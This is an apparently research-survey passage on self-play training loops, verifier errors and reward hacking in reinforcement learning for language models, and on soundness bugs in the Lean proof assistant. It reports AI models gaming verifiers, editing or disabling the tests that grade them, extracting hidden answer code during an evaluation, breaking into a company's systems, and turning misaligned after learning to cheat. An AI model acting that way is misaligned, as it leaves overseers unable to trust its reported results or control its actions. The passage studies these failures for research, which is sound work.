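$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver gets a task right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ attempts. The average of $1-\bar r$ is $1-p$. The zero for unsolved tasks removes the cases in which every attempt fails, which have probability $(1-p)^n$ and would otherwise earn 1. The expected reward is therefore

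$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time ($p\approx0.26$). With 32 attempts, it is highest for harder tasks, at $p\approx0.11$.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Alibaba's programming model, on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the gain came in mathematics, although all the training tasks were about programs. The best model of the same size trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%, but it started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8%. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero raised the score from 16.0% to 19.2%, slightly less than the 20.5% reached by training on human-written mathematics problems. The method therefore comes close to training on human-written problems but does not clearly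 beat it.

Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

Rewarding the proposer contributed less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general-purpose model still scored 45.4%. Task variety mattered more. The model scored 43.8% when the proposer wasn't shown the past tasks it is normally asked to differ from, and 43.3% when training used only deduction tasks.

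The interpreter checks answers but not the reasoning that leads to them. The Llama model occasionally produced worrying text, including an aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a loop still needs human oversight even when it uses no human-written tasks.

### Proofs, documents and games

In formal mathematics, one role can state a conjecture while the other tries to prove it. Zhao and colleagues cite Minimo, a 2024 system that trains the two roles together, and STP also conjectures and proves in Lean. Like AlphaProof, such systems don't need existing solutions to the problems. But a failed attempt is harder to interpret than in Absolute Zero, where every valid program has an output. A conjecture that the solver can't prove may be false or just too hard. Lean also accepts a correct proof whether the statement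 is trivial or interesting.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) cites SPICE as a system that grounds self-play in document collections and SPIRAL as one that grounds it in games. An answer taken from a document comes from outside the model, but it is only as reliable as the document, and a badly worded question may still not match the answer. In a game, the rules determine the result, so the model doesn't have to write questions.

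In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the negotiation game Deal or No Deal against itself. Two players divide some books, hats and balls, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. After exchanging messages, each privately submits the items it claims. If the two claims don't add up to the whole collection, both players score zero. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores.

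The model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 points out of 10. The share of inconsistent messages in its games with itself fell from 27% to 6%. A message counted as inconsistent if it misstated what an item was worth to the player, claimed an impossible number of items or contradicted the agreed deal. GPT-4 labeled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100. The rules don't reward consistency directly, but a player who claims something other than the agreed deal usually scores zero, so the filter tends to drop those games. The count combines the three kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether misstatements of value fell as much as the others.

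Most of the improvement came from reaching a deal more often. When the model played itself, it reached a deal in 6.8% of games before training and 96.4% after. Among games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise with training, so the model had learned to follow the rules and finish games, not to bargain better.

In another version, each player's reward was its own points minus the other player's. The model adopted a private convention of submitting the items that the *other* player should receive. Two copies that do this still make matching claims, so the game accepts the deal. People didn't know the convention, and in preliminary tests about 95% of their games with the model ended without a deal. The rules scored every game correctly, but the training games never included a partner who read the instructions normally.

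### Majority votes on self-written questions

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) start from a single prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. A proposer writes a question, a solver answers it four times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Without updates to the proposer, accuracy still reached 93.4% and 56.3%.

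These runs lasted 100 steps, and the figures are the best test scores within them, averaged over three runs. They show that the method can help early on, but they don't cover later training, when voting usually fails.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, training a questioner and a solver in turn from the same starting model. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the majority answer, and the solver then trains on the majority answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues reported improvements after three rounds, including 3.8 points on general reasoning tests for an 8-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues continued to ten rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

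The pseudo-labels got worse as well. In each round, Li and colleagues sampled 200 generated questions, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solve the well-posed ones, and compared its answers with the majority votes. By round ten, the votes matched its answers on only 2% of those questions. Harder questions could explain part of the decline, but the solver had also become worse at the fixed benchmarks.

R-Quest, a version of the loop, still uses majority votes but screens out questions that are ill-posed or repetitive. Its pseudo-label accuracy started at a similar level and was still 55% in round ten, while the model's benchmark average reached 51.9%. The model improved even though almost half the votes on well-posed questions were wrong. That is possible if the wrong votes have little in common and their effects on training mostly cancel.

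| Loop | Source of tasks | Source of answers | Gain | Where progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7B programming model | Programs the model writes | Running the program | 40.2% to 50.4% on coding and mathematics | Still improving after 200 steps; the 3B model levelled off |
| Negotiation, own points count | Random sets of items | Rules of the game | 0.8 to 4.9 points against people | Level or falling after about ten rounds |
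| Negotiation, point difference counts | Random sets of items | Rules of the game | None against GPT-4 | No progress outside self-play |
| Self-Questioning, multiplication | Questions the model writes | Majority of four answers | 79.1% to 94.8% | Unknown beyond 100 steps |
| R-Zero, 4B model | Questions the model writes | Majority vote | 46.2% to 49.1% on mathematics | Round three, then a fall to 34.6% |
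| R-Quest, 4B model | The same, after screening | Majority vote | 46.2% to 51.9% on mathematics | Best in round ten, the last one |

The rows cover different models and tests, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. The last column is more useful, but it depends on how long each group kept training. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that read images, reports scores still rising in round five. That run is too short to rule out a later decline like R-Zero's.

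### Ill-posed questions

A question may lack a condition, contradict itself or allow several answers. In one of the harder problems that Chen and colleagues show from their arithmetic run, $384\div(52\times2)+7^3-111$, the solver rounded $384\div104$ down to 3 and answered 235. The correct value is about 235.7, and the question doesn't ask for whole numbers. If most attempts round the same way, the vote rewards them all.

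GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of R-Zero's questions valid in round one and 39.5% in round five. The loop's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the answers agree, because those should be neither trivial nor hopeless, but only 28% of the questions it kept in round five were valid. These figures imply that a valid question was only about 0.6 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. One possible explanation is that attempts at an ambiguous question tend to fill in the missing details differently, so the answers split and the question looks usefully difficult.

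To see whether this harms the solver, Li and colleagues trained it on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other, with difficulty changed as little as possible. The solver scored 46.2% before training, 46.5% after training on the set with invalid questions, and 49.9% after training on the repaired set. Nearly all the benefit of training disappeared when 40% of the questions were invalid.

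In R-Quest, the solver first trains to answer "invalid" when a question has a flaw, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labeled. If most of its attempts return "invalid", the questioner loses reward and the loop drops the question from training. From round four on, at least 94.5% of the questions were valid. On a separate set of questions, the round-ten solver caught 86% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy on that set implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. A loop can tolerate these rejections if it has an unlimited supply of questions.

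R-Quest therefore uses outside information, even though it calls no stronger model once the loop is running. The outside labels enter at the start and make up a tenth of each round's training data, which probably helps keep the solver's judgment of which questions are valid from drifting. Freezing that judgment gave a best score of 49.9% over five rounds, against 51.6% when the solver kept training it on data that included the fixed labels.

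Running a program removes most of the ambiguity in a question, because whatever the program returns is the right answer. Induction tasks are an exception, since many programs fit any handful of examples. The solver therefore also gets a description, but Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on what it says. The interpreter would accept a task whose description contradicts its program, and a solver that followed the description would then fail.

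### Questions that narrow to a few types

A loop can also keep producing valid questions that are very similar. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol group R-Zero's training questions by their mathematical structure, ignoring differences in wording and numbers. The five most common types made up 17% of the sample in round one and 69% in round five.

R-Zero penalizes repetition based on wording. It clusters questions by the phrases they share, then deducts from each question's reward the size of its cluster divided by the size of the batch. Suppose half of a batch of 64 questions are versions of one problem. If they form a single cluster, each loses $32/64=0.5$. If differences in wording split them into 16 clusters of two, each loses only $2/64\approx0.03$. In the round-five sample, the most common type of question was spread over 22 clusters.

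R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the original model to check whether each question is really the same exercise as any of eight others from the same batch. If it matches any of them, the proposer gets no reward. A question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch is of the same type, and a 6% chance if 30% is. With this check, the five largest types made up 24% of the round-five sample. Comparing each question with 16 others made the questions even more varied, but the solver did worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which are useful practice.

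These measurements come from a loop that trains on votes. A check on answers wouldn't prevent the same narrowing, because it applies to one answer at a time and doesn't take into account what the proposer wrote before. R-Quest screens for both validity and novelty, and the validity screen mattered more over ten rounds. The solver's scores collapsed late in training without it, while removing the novelty screen led to a milder decline that left scores above the starting level.

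The range of questions also depends on how the loop begins. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, whose requests were the most varied among the models they name, produced about 12 and 11 kinds. Drawing on a whole pool of 175 human-written requests raised the number to 29, more than the 20 in the pool itself. Expanding on a few examples at a time kept the variety closer to the pool's. They measured variety only at the outset, not how it changes over rounds of training.

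### Rewards for difficulty

If the proposer in Absolute Zero always earned $1-\bar r$, it would earn most from tasks that the solver never gets right. One such task is a program that repeats a scrambling calculation thousands of times. It has a definite output that Python can check, but the solver can't follow the calculation. The rule that unsolved tasks earn nothing is meant to remove this incentive.

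It doesn't block tasks that depend on luck. Suppose the scrambling program returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. A solver that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and with eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is 0.65, almost the maximum. The answers are correct, but there is nothing useful to learn. The success rate alone can't distinguish a task the solver is beginning to master from one where it is guessing.

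For programming tasks, the reward in Self-Questioning Language Models can even favor mistakes in the tests. The proposer writes a problem with five tests and earns 1 if the solver's program passes some of them but not all. If the program is correct, the proposer earns 0 when all five tests are right, but 1 when one of them has the wrong expected output. The tests run on a computer, but the model in training wrote the expected results, so they are not a verifier in the sense used here. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no safeguard on the quality of the questions, and they do not report how often the tests were wrong.

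### How much a loop can learn from its own questions

Information theory gives a rough limit on what a verdict can add. If the solver is right with probability $p$, a verdict of right or wrong on one attempt carries at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when the solver is right half the time, 0.81 at a quarter, 0.08 at 1%, and nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Repetition therefore exhausts a question type. Once the solver gets 99% of a type right, each further verdict carries less than a tenth of a bit. The scrambling program shows that this is only an upper limit, since its verdicts carry 0.81 bits each about something that helps with no other task.

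A majority vote adds no new information about the right answer, because the program computes it from the solver's own attempts. Training on it can still help by sharpening the solver's existing preferences, but the gains are limited. Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen mathematics models repeatedly on pseudo-labels. The smaller one rose from 37.1% to 40.3% by the third round and the larger one from 45.3% to 50.6%, after which further rounds added little or made the models worse. The researchers attribute the plateau to errors accumulating in the pseudo-labels.

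They propose tracking the model's uncertainty about each new batch of questions and moving to less familiar tasks when that uncertainty keeps falling. They have not tested this in a full loop. Falling uncertainty could mean the solver has mastered the questions, but uncertainty would also fall in the voted runs that ended with "1" as the answer to everything. Checking even a small sample of the answers against an outside source would tell the two cases apart.

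## Code tests and answer checkers that accept wrong work

An *accepted error* is a wrong output that the verifier passes, such as a program that mishandles duplicates when no test contains any. A fixed verifier passes the same errors in every round, so training can turn a rare mistake into the policy's usual answer. Whether that happens depends partly on how often the policy solves the task correctly.

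### The same fault on an easy task and a hard one

Suppose a test suite accepts some wrong programs, and these make up 1% of the policy's attempts. On an easy task where 50% of attempts are correct, 98% of the rewarded attempts are correct. On a hard task where only 0.1% of attempts are correct, 91% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

If the policy retrains on its rewarded attempts at the hard task, honest solutions rise from 0.1% to 9% of attempts, and wrong solutions that pass the check rise from 1% to 91%. Every attempt now passes, so further rounds of retraining change nothing and the policy stays at 9% correct.

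With few samples the odds are worse. In 16 attempts at the hard task, the policy has a 15% chance of producing at least one accepted error and a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If only one attempt is accepted, GRPO gives it a weight of +3.87 whether or not it is correct, so the policy will usually start learning the error before it samples a correct solution.

Tests that reject correct work also raise the share of rewarded attempts that are errors. Suppose the tests for the easy task require a detail missing from the instructions, and 49 out of 50 honest solutions fail for that reason. Honest solutions that pass and errors that pass then each make up 1% of attempts, so half the rewarded attempts are errors.

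### When accepted errors grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when policy-gradient training increases the share of errors among accepted outputs. They sort outputs into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and assume that the verifier passes every correct output. Let $p$ be the chance that an output passes and $q$ the share of passing outputs that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, regardless of $q$.

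For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more likely fastest. The share $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

Moya and colleagues call the product $(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)$ *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor errors over correct outputs. For example, a policy might learn to read the tests in its prompt more closely, which helps it write correct code but helps it even more to write code that fits only those tests. The product is negative when the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor correct outputs over errors.

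The remaining term, $q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2$, is the *hack bias*. It is never negative. It grows with $q$ because common errors contribute more to each update, so they tend to become more common.

In the simplest case, the policy has one task and three possible outputs, one of each kind, each with its own parameter. The leakage is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so errors increase relative to correct outputs when $2q>1$, meaning that errors make up more than half of the accepted outputs. This happens on the hard task, where $q$ is 0.91, but on the easy task $q$ is 0.02 and errors decrease relative to correct outputs.

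A neural network's outputs share parameters, so the threshold can be lower than half. Moya and colleagues trained a small simulated policy whose outputs shared parameters, and its share of errors grew from 30%.

Correct outputs can increase while the pass rate rises quickly, even if errors increase faster. The chance of a correct output is $p(1-q)$, and its rate of change is $(1-q)\dot p-p\dot q$, where a dot means change over time. In the simulations, correctness rose along with the reward when errors started at 10%, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at 50%. The condition describes a single moment of an idealized process with exact gradients and tiny steps, so it can hold at one point in training and fail at another.

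### What the training record cannot reveal

Even a complete record of a run's prompts, outputs, verdicts and parameters isn't enough for a developer to tell whether the verifier accepted any wrong outputs. Suppose every accepted output is correct in one version of a run and some are wrong in another. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the policy changes in the same way and the records are statistically identical. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often in both.

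Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any accepted output, there is a version of the run in which it is correct and another in which it is wrong, and Moya and colleagues prove that a method using only the record must mislabel it at least half the time in one of them. They also prove that no procedure that adjusts training using only the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct outputs, because an update that removes errors in one version removes correct outputs in another version where the correct and wrong outputs are swapped. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model also uses only the record, so it can't provide this guarantee.

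These proofs rule out guarantees, but monitoring can still work in practice. A person reading a program can notice that it handles only the tested inputs by using knowledge of the task that the verdicts don't contain.

### Correcting the updates with audits

An audit establishes whether an accepted output is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the update itself. If $g$ is the update from the verifier's rewards and $p_A$ is the probability of the errors that audits have found, the corrected update is

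$$g-\lambda P\,\nabla p_A,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $P$ removes any part of the push that lies along $g$. Without $P$, pushing against the errors could also suppress correct outputs that share parameters with them. With $P$, the correction doesn't affect how fast the pass rate grows. Since every passing output is either correct or an error, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct outputs.

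One experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to some rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so an answer that copied the hint passed. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised it to 95.2%.

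Partial audits probably worked so well because the policy cheated mainly by copying the hint, so any sample of accepted answers contained many examples of it. But real test suites can have many unrelated gaps. The proof holds only if the audits cover every error the policy produces and the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors.

### Random and systematic errors

A wrong verdict does less harm if the policy can't learn to cause it. Wilson and colleagues flipped verdicts at random and found that random errors slow learning but don't change its direction. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when 30% were reversed.

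Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the answer looks like. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. A program can check these sums exactly, so they could add faults to the verifier and still measure true accuracy. With an exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

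Wrong rejections mostly caused delays. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic accepted errors had more serious effects:

- **Answers close to the right one.** By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers passed, and learning stalled below the level that an exact verifier reached. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it passed fewer errors at first, but the result was worse.
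- **Answers containing "Certainly".** The model opened its answers with this word and went on to reason mostly correctly. Accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an exact verifier, in the figures that Gupta and Joshi give.
- **Answers containing "python".** The model wrote code that it never ran and made up the output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to the behavior that accompanies each. They measured how much better or worse than average the answers containing each phrase were before training. Rewarding a common phrase associated with bad answers led to collapse, while rewarding a common phrase associated with good answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with bad answers tended to disappear. The verifier's initial error rate therefore did not predict the result.

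Some tests that accept wrong code do little damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang in which gaps in the tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems. The errors did not multiply over 800 training steps.

### Lists in place of rules

A verifier can also run its check perfectly and still accept work that doesn't do the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, told them which ones go east, and asked for a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checked whether the answer labeled every given train correctly, so a model could pass by listing the trains that go east, without finding a rule. Some models disguised the list as a rule that named particular cars.

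To catch answers that list trains instead of giving a rule, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and kept everything else the same, which breaks a list but not a real rule. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the original check but failed with the new names, and GPT-5 nano gave 368. Half of GPT-5 nano's cases came from the hardest 250 tasks, where it listed trains 74% of the time. GPT-5 mini gave no such answers at low effort, 32 at medium effort, and more than 80 at high effort.

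Helff and colleagues found no such answers from models trained without RLVR, but they could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and the models differ in many other ways. Some models trained with RLVR gave none either. OLMo-3 32B gave none, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, gave 13.

Their training experiment gives better evidence of a cause, because they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the verifier. With the original check, the reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the renamed-task score stalled, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 at step 500. With the renamed check as the verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

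### Testing a verifier before training

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many odd or broken inputs to find its bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzed simple verifiers that had deliberate but realistic flaws. These verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong requests to software tools and 56% of wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of the same cases.

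The checks were added one at a time. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate of accepted errors from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero. For code, checking the program's return value instead of its printed text cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests cut it to zero.

Ray also ran a simple search that had access only to the rewards, not the verifier's code. With the flawed mathematics checker, the search ended with a reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers were correct. The search chose from a fixed set of answer templates that included the exploits, so the result shows how quickly optimization finds a known flaw but doesn't measure how often real verifiers have one.

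Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, asked which faults do damage when a model actually trains on them. Their task was to explain why a security policy allows or blocks a request. The policy covers 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features of a request caused the decision. They built seven faulty verifiers, which:

- checked only the decision;
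- checked only whether the stated reasons were enough to imply the decision;
- checked only whether the model had included the reasons that matter;
- misread the stated reasons at random;
- lumped similar features together;
- used an outdated policy with a rule missing;
- left the reading to a language model.

Before training, they measured how often each verifier would prefer the worse of two explanations. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps and scored its explanations exactly. It started at 0.731 out of 1. For four of the verifiers and the exact one, the results were:

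| What the verifier checks | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, exactly | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| The decision only | 50% | 0.71 |
| Whether the reasons are enough | 21% | 0.67 |
| Whether the important reasons are there | 13% | 0.69 |
| Reasons, with similar features lumped together | 3% | 0.84 and 0.81 (two runs) |

The model learned to pad its explanations when the verifier ignored superfluous reasons. One explanation listed eight features when only three decided the case. In the run that rewarded sufficient reasons, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell. When the verifier checked only the decision, the model learned almost nothing, because nearly every answer had the right decision and all the weights were zero in 137 of the 150 steps.

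An audit of the verifier predicted which kind of failure would occur, based on how often the verifier preferred the worse explanation, whether it tended to score too high or too low, and a short trial run. The size of the damage did not replicate across models and training setups. The audit also needs an exact verifier for comparison, which most tasks lack.

### When the policy can change the check

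A coding model often has permission to edit files, including the tests that grade it. The tests then stop being a verifier, because the model can change their verdict by editing them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small version of this situation. The model has to combine some numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test. A separate program, which the model never sees, checks the answer against the original problem.

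Two of the eight models trained directly on this task learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, before giving them the same reinforcement learning. About 190 of those solutions (1.2%) cheated, but stayed in the data because the filter kept anything that passed the test. By Gupta and Joshi's count, two of the six then learned to cheat. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its answers.

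The models cheated in different ways depending on how they had learned to do it. Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from examples, disabled the test. A smaller Qwen model, which found the exploit itself, changed the target to a number it could reach. As cheating spread, honest performance stalled or fell. Khalifa and colleagues also report that models went on to cheat on other programming benchmarks.

### Cheating in large models

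This kind of tampering also occurs in the training of commercial models. Khalifa and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that documented it, one by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI and the other by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks began to misbehave in other ways, which they call *emergent misalignment*, so a faulty test may do harm well beyond the tasks it grades.

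*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests one proposed remedy by first training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that describe cheating on code tests as compatible with good behavior. The documents were meant to stop the model from treating such cheating as a sign of bad character. The model was then trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, where it could earn the reward by keeping the tests from running or by fitting its code to the expected results. According to the paper's full title, the documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

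Finished models also cheat on tests. In June 2026, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

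The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The cheating appeared in an evaluation, so it doesn't show which training tasks, if any, taught the behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

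### Tests that err in both directions

The best-studied tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in a real software project. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for half of the tasks and found that about one in five accepted solutions from the top 30 systems was wrong. The best system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

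Many of the original tests are also too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The proportion is probably lower among the other tasks, since models failed them less often.

Training tasks have this problem too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym training collection and judged that 1,091 had tests that may reject a correct solution. Two AI models from different companies did the judging, and they had to support each objection with either a concrete alternative solution that the tests rejected or a concrete counterexample. Such tests make accepted errors more influential because they remove honest solutions from the rewarded attempts, as the arithmetic of the easy and hard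 tasks shows.

### Remedies and their limits

Hidden tests keep a policy from copying the expected results, but the policy can still earn the reward for wrong behavior that the tests don't check. Keeping the tests hidden can also be difficult, as GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions show.

Stricter tests take a lot of work and can reject correct solutions. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempts to repair a task succeeded. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close gaps were defective and rejected the reference solution.

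SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, went through a much larger repair. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), its makers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and strengthened the shared test program for all of them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and had a model look for wrong solutions that would pass, once without seeing the tests and once with them. The model found such a solution for 23 of them. Some of these solutions handled only the cases in the tests. The same attack succeeded on just 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, so careful design can make such gaps much rarer.

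Occasional exact checks during training can repair some of the damage. Egashira and colleagues prevented most plateaus by replacing their faulty verifier with the exact one every tenth step. Where the fault led to collapse, they needed the exact verifier every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the feature that triggered the fault and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. That was harmless when the feature was a word in the text, but it would not be harmless if the feature were tampering with tests, even in a program that also solved the task.

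Audits can miss gaps that the policy hasn't found yet. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers collected short texts that had fooled a judge model and trained the judge to reject them. The average number of wrong answers it accepted during training fell from 655 to 42, but a new search still found texts that fooled the improved judge 9% to 31% of the time. Similarly, new attackers kept finding ways to beat each defended version of KataGo.

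## Gaps in proof assistants used as reward

A proof assistant is a much stricter verifier than a set of tests, which try a program on only a few inputs. Lean checks every step of a proof, so a proof that passes should hold in every case. But this depends on several pieces of software working correctly, and on the formal statement meaning what its writer intended. Policies in training have already exploited gaps around Lean's check, and in 2026 people working with AI models found faults in the check itself.

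### What Lean checks

A Lean file is text that states a theorem and usually proves it with tactics. Lean runs the tactics to build a *proof term*, which spells out the whole argument in Lean's basic language. A small program, the *kernel*, then checks the term against the statement.

Take the statement $P\land Q\to Q\land P$, or "if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold". In Lean, a proof of $P\land Q$ is a pair $h$ made of a proof of P, $h_1$, and a proof of Q, $h_2$. A proof of the whole statement is a function that turns such a pair into a proof of $Q\land P$:

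$$\lambda h.\;\langle h_2,\,h_1\rangle .$$

The kernel infers that $h_2$ proves Q and $h_1$ proves P, so the new pair proves $Q\land P$, as the statement requires. If a faulty tactic produced $\langle h_1,h_2\rangle$ instead, the kernel would reject it because it proves $P\land Q$. The kernel therefore blocks false proofs even when a tactic has bugs or a language model writes nonsense.

A proof can also rest on *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses only three standard axioms. An unfinished proof may contain the placeholder "sorry", which acts as an axiom that proves anything. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

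In Lean's logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can't be true, so one such bug is enough to prove every theorem. This is worse for training than a gap in a test suite, which a policy can usually exploit on only one task. A policy that learned to write a proof of False could earn full reward on every problem. The wrongly accepted proofs would share a cause, and Wilson and colleagues found that errors with a shared cause add up across a batch instead of cancelling.

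### Faults in the kernel

Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, over its whole release history. In 2026, researchers began using strong AI models to search proof assistants for such bugs. In March, Tristan Stérin reported seven proofs of False in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, found with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Lean's release notes of July 22 describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

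Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture and contained no placeholders. The conjecture, which nobody has settled, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When a definition nested one type of object inside another, the kernel built a simplified version that could omit an argument, and it never checked the omitted argument. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. De Moura stresses that Lean's logic is sound and that the program applied it incorrectly.

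Kumar's file had also passed *nanoda*, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the argument that Lean skipped, but an unrelated bug made it omit a comparison of two names. The file filled the argument that Lean skipped with an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the file passed the older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

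More fixes followed. The table lists the faults that Lean's release notes between July and September class as soundness problems. *Comparator* is a program that rechecks a proof in a separate process, and *lean4lean* is a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean.

| Fix released | Type of fault | What rejects the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Missing check in one kind of definition | Comparator |
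| July 28 | Argument lost inside a nested definition | An up-to-date nanoda, but not Comparator alone |
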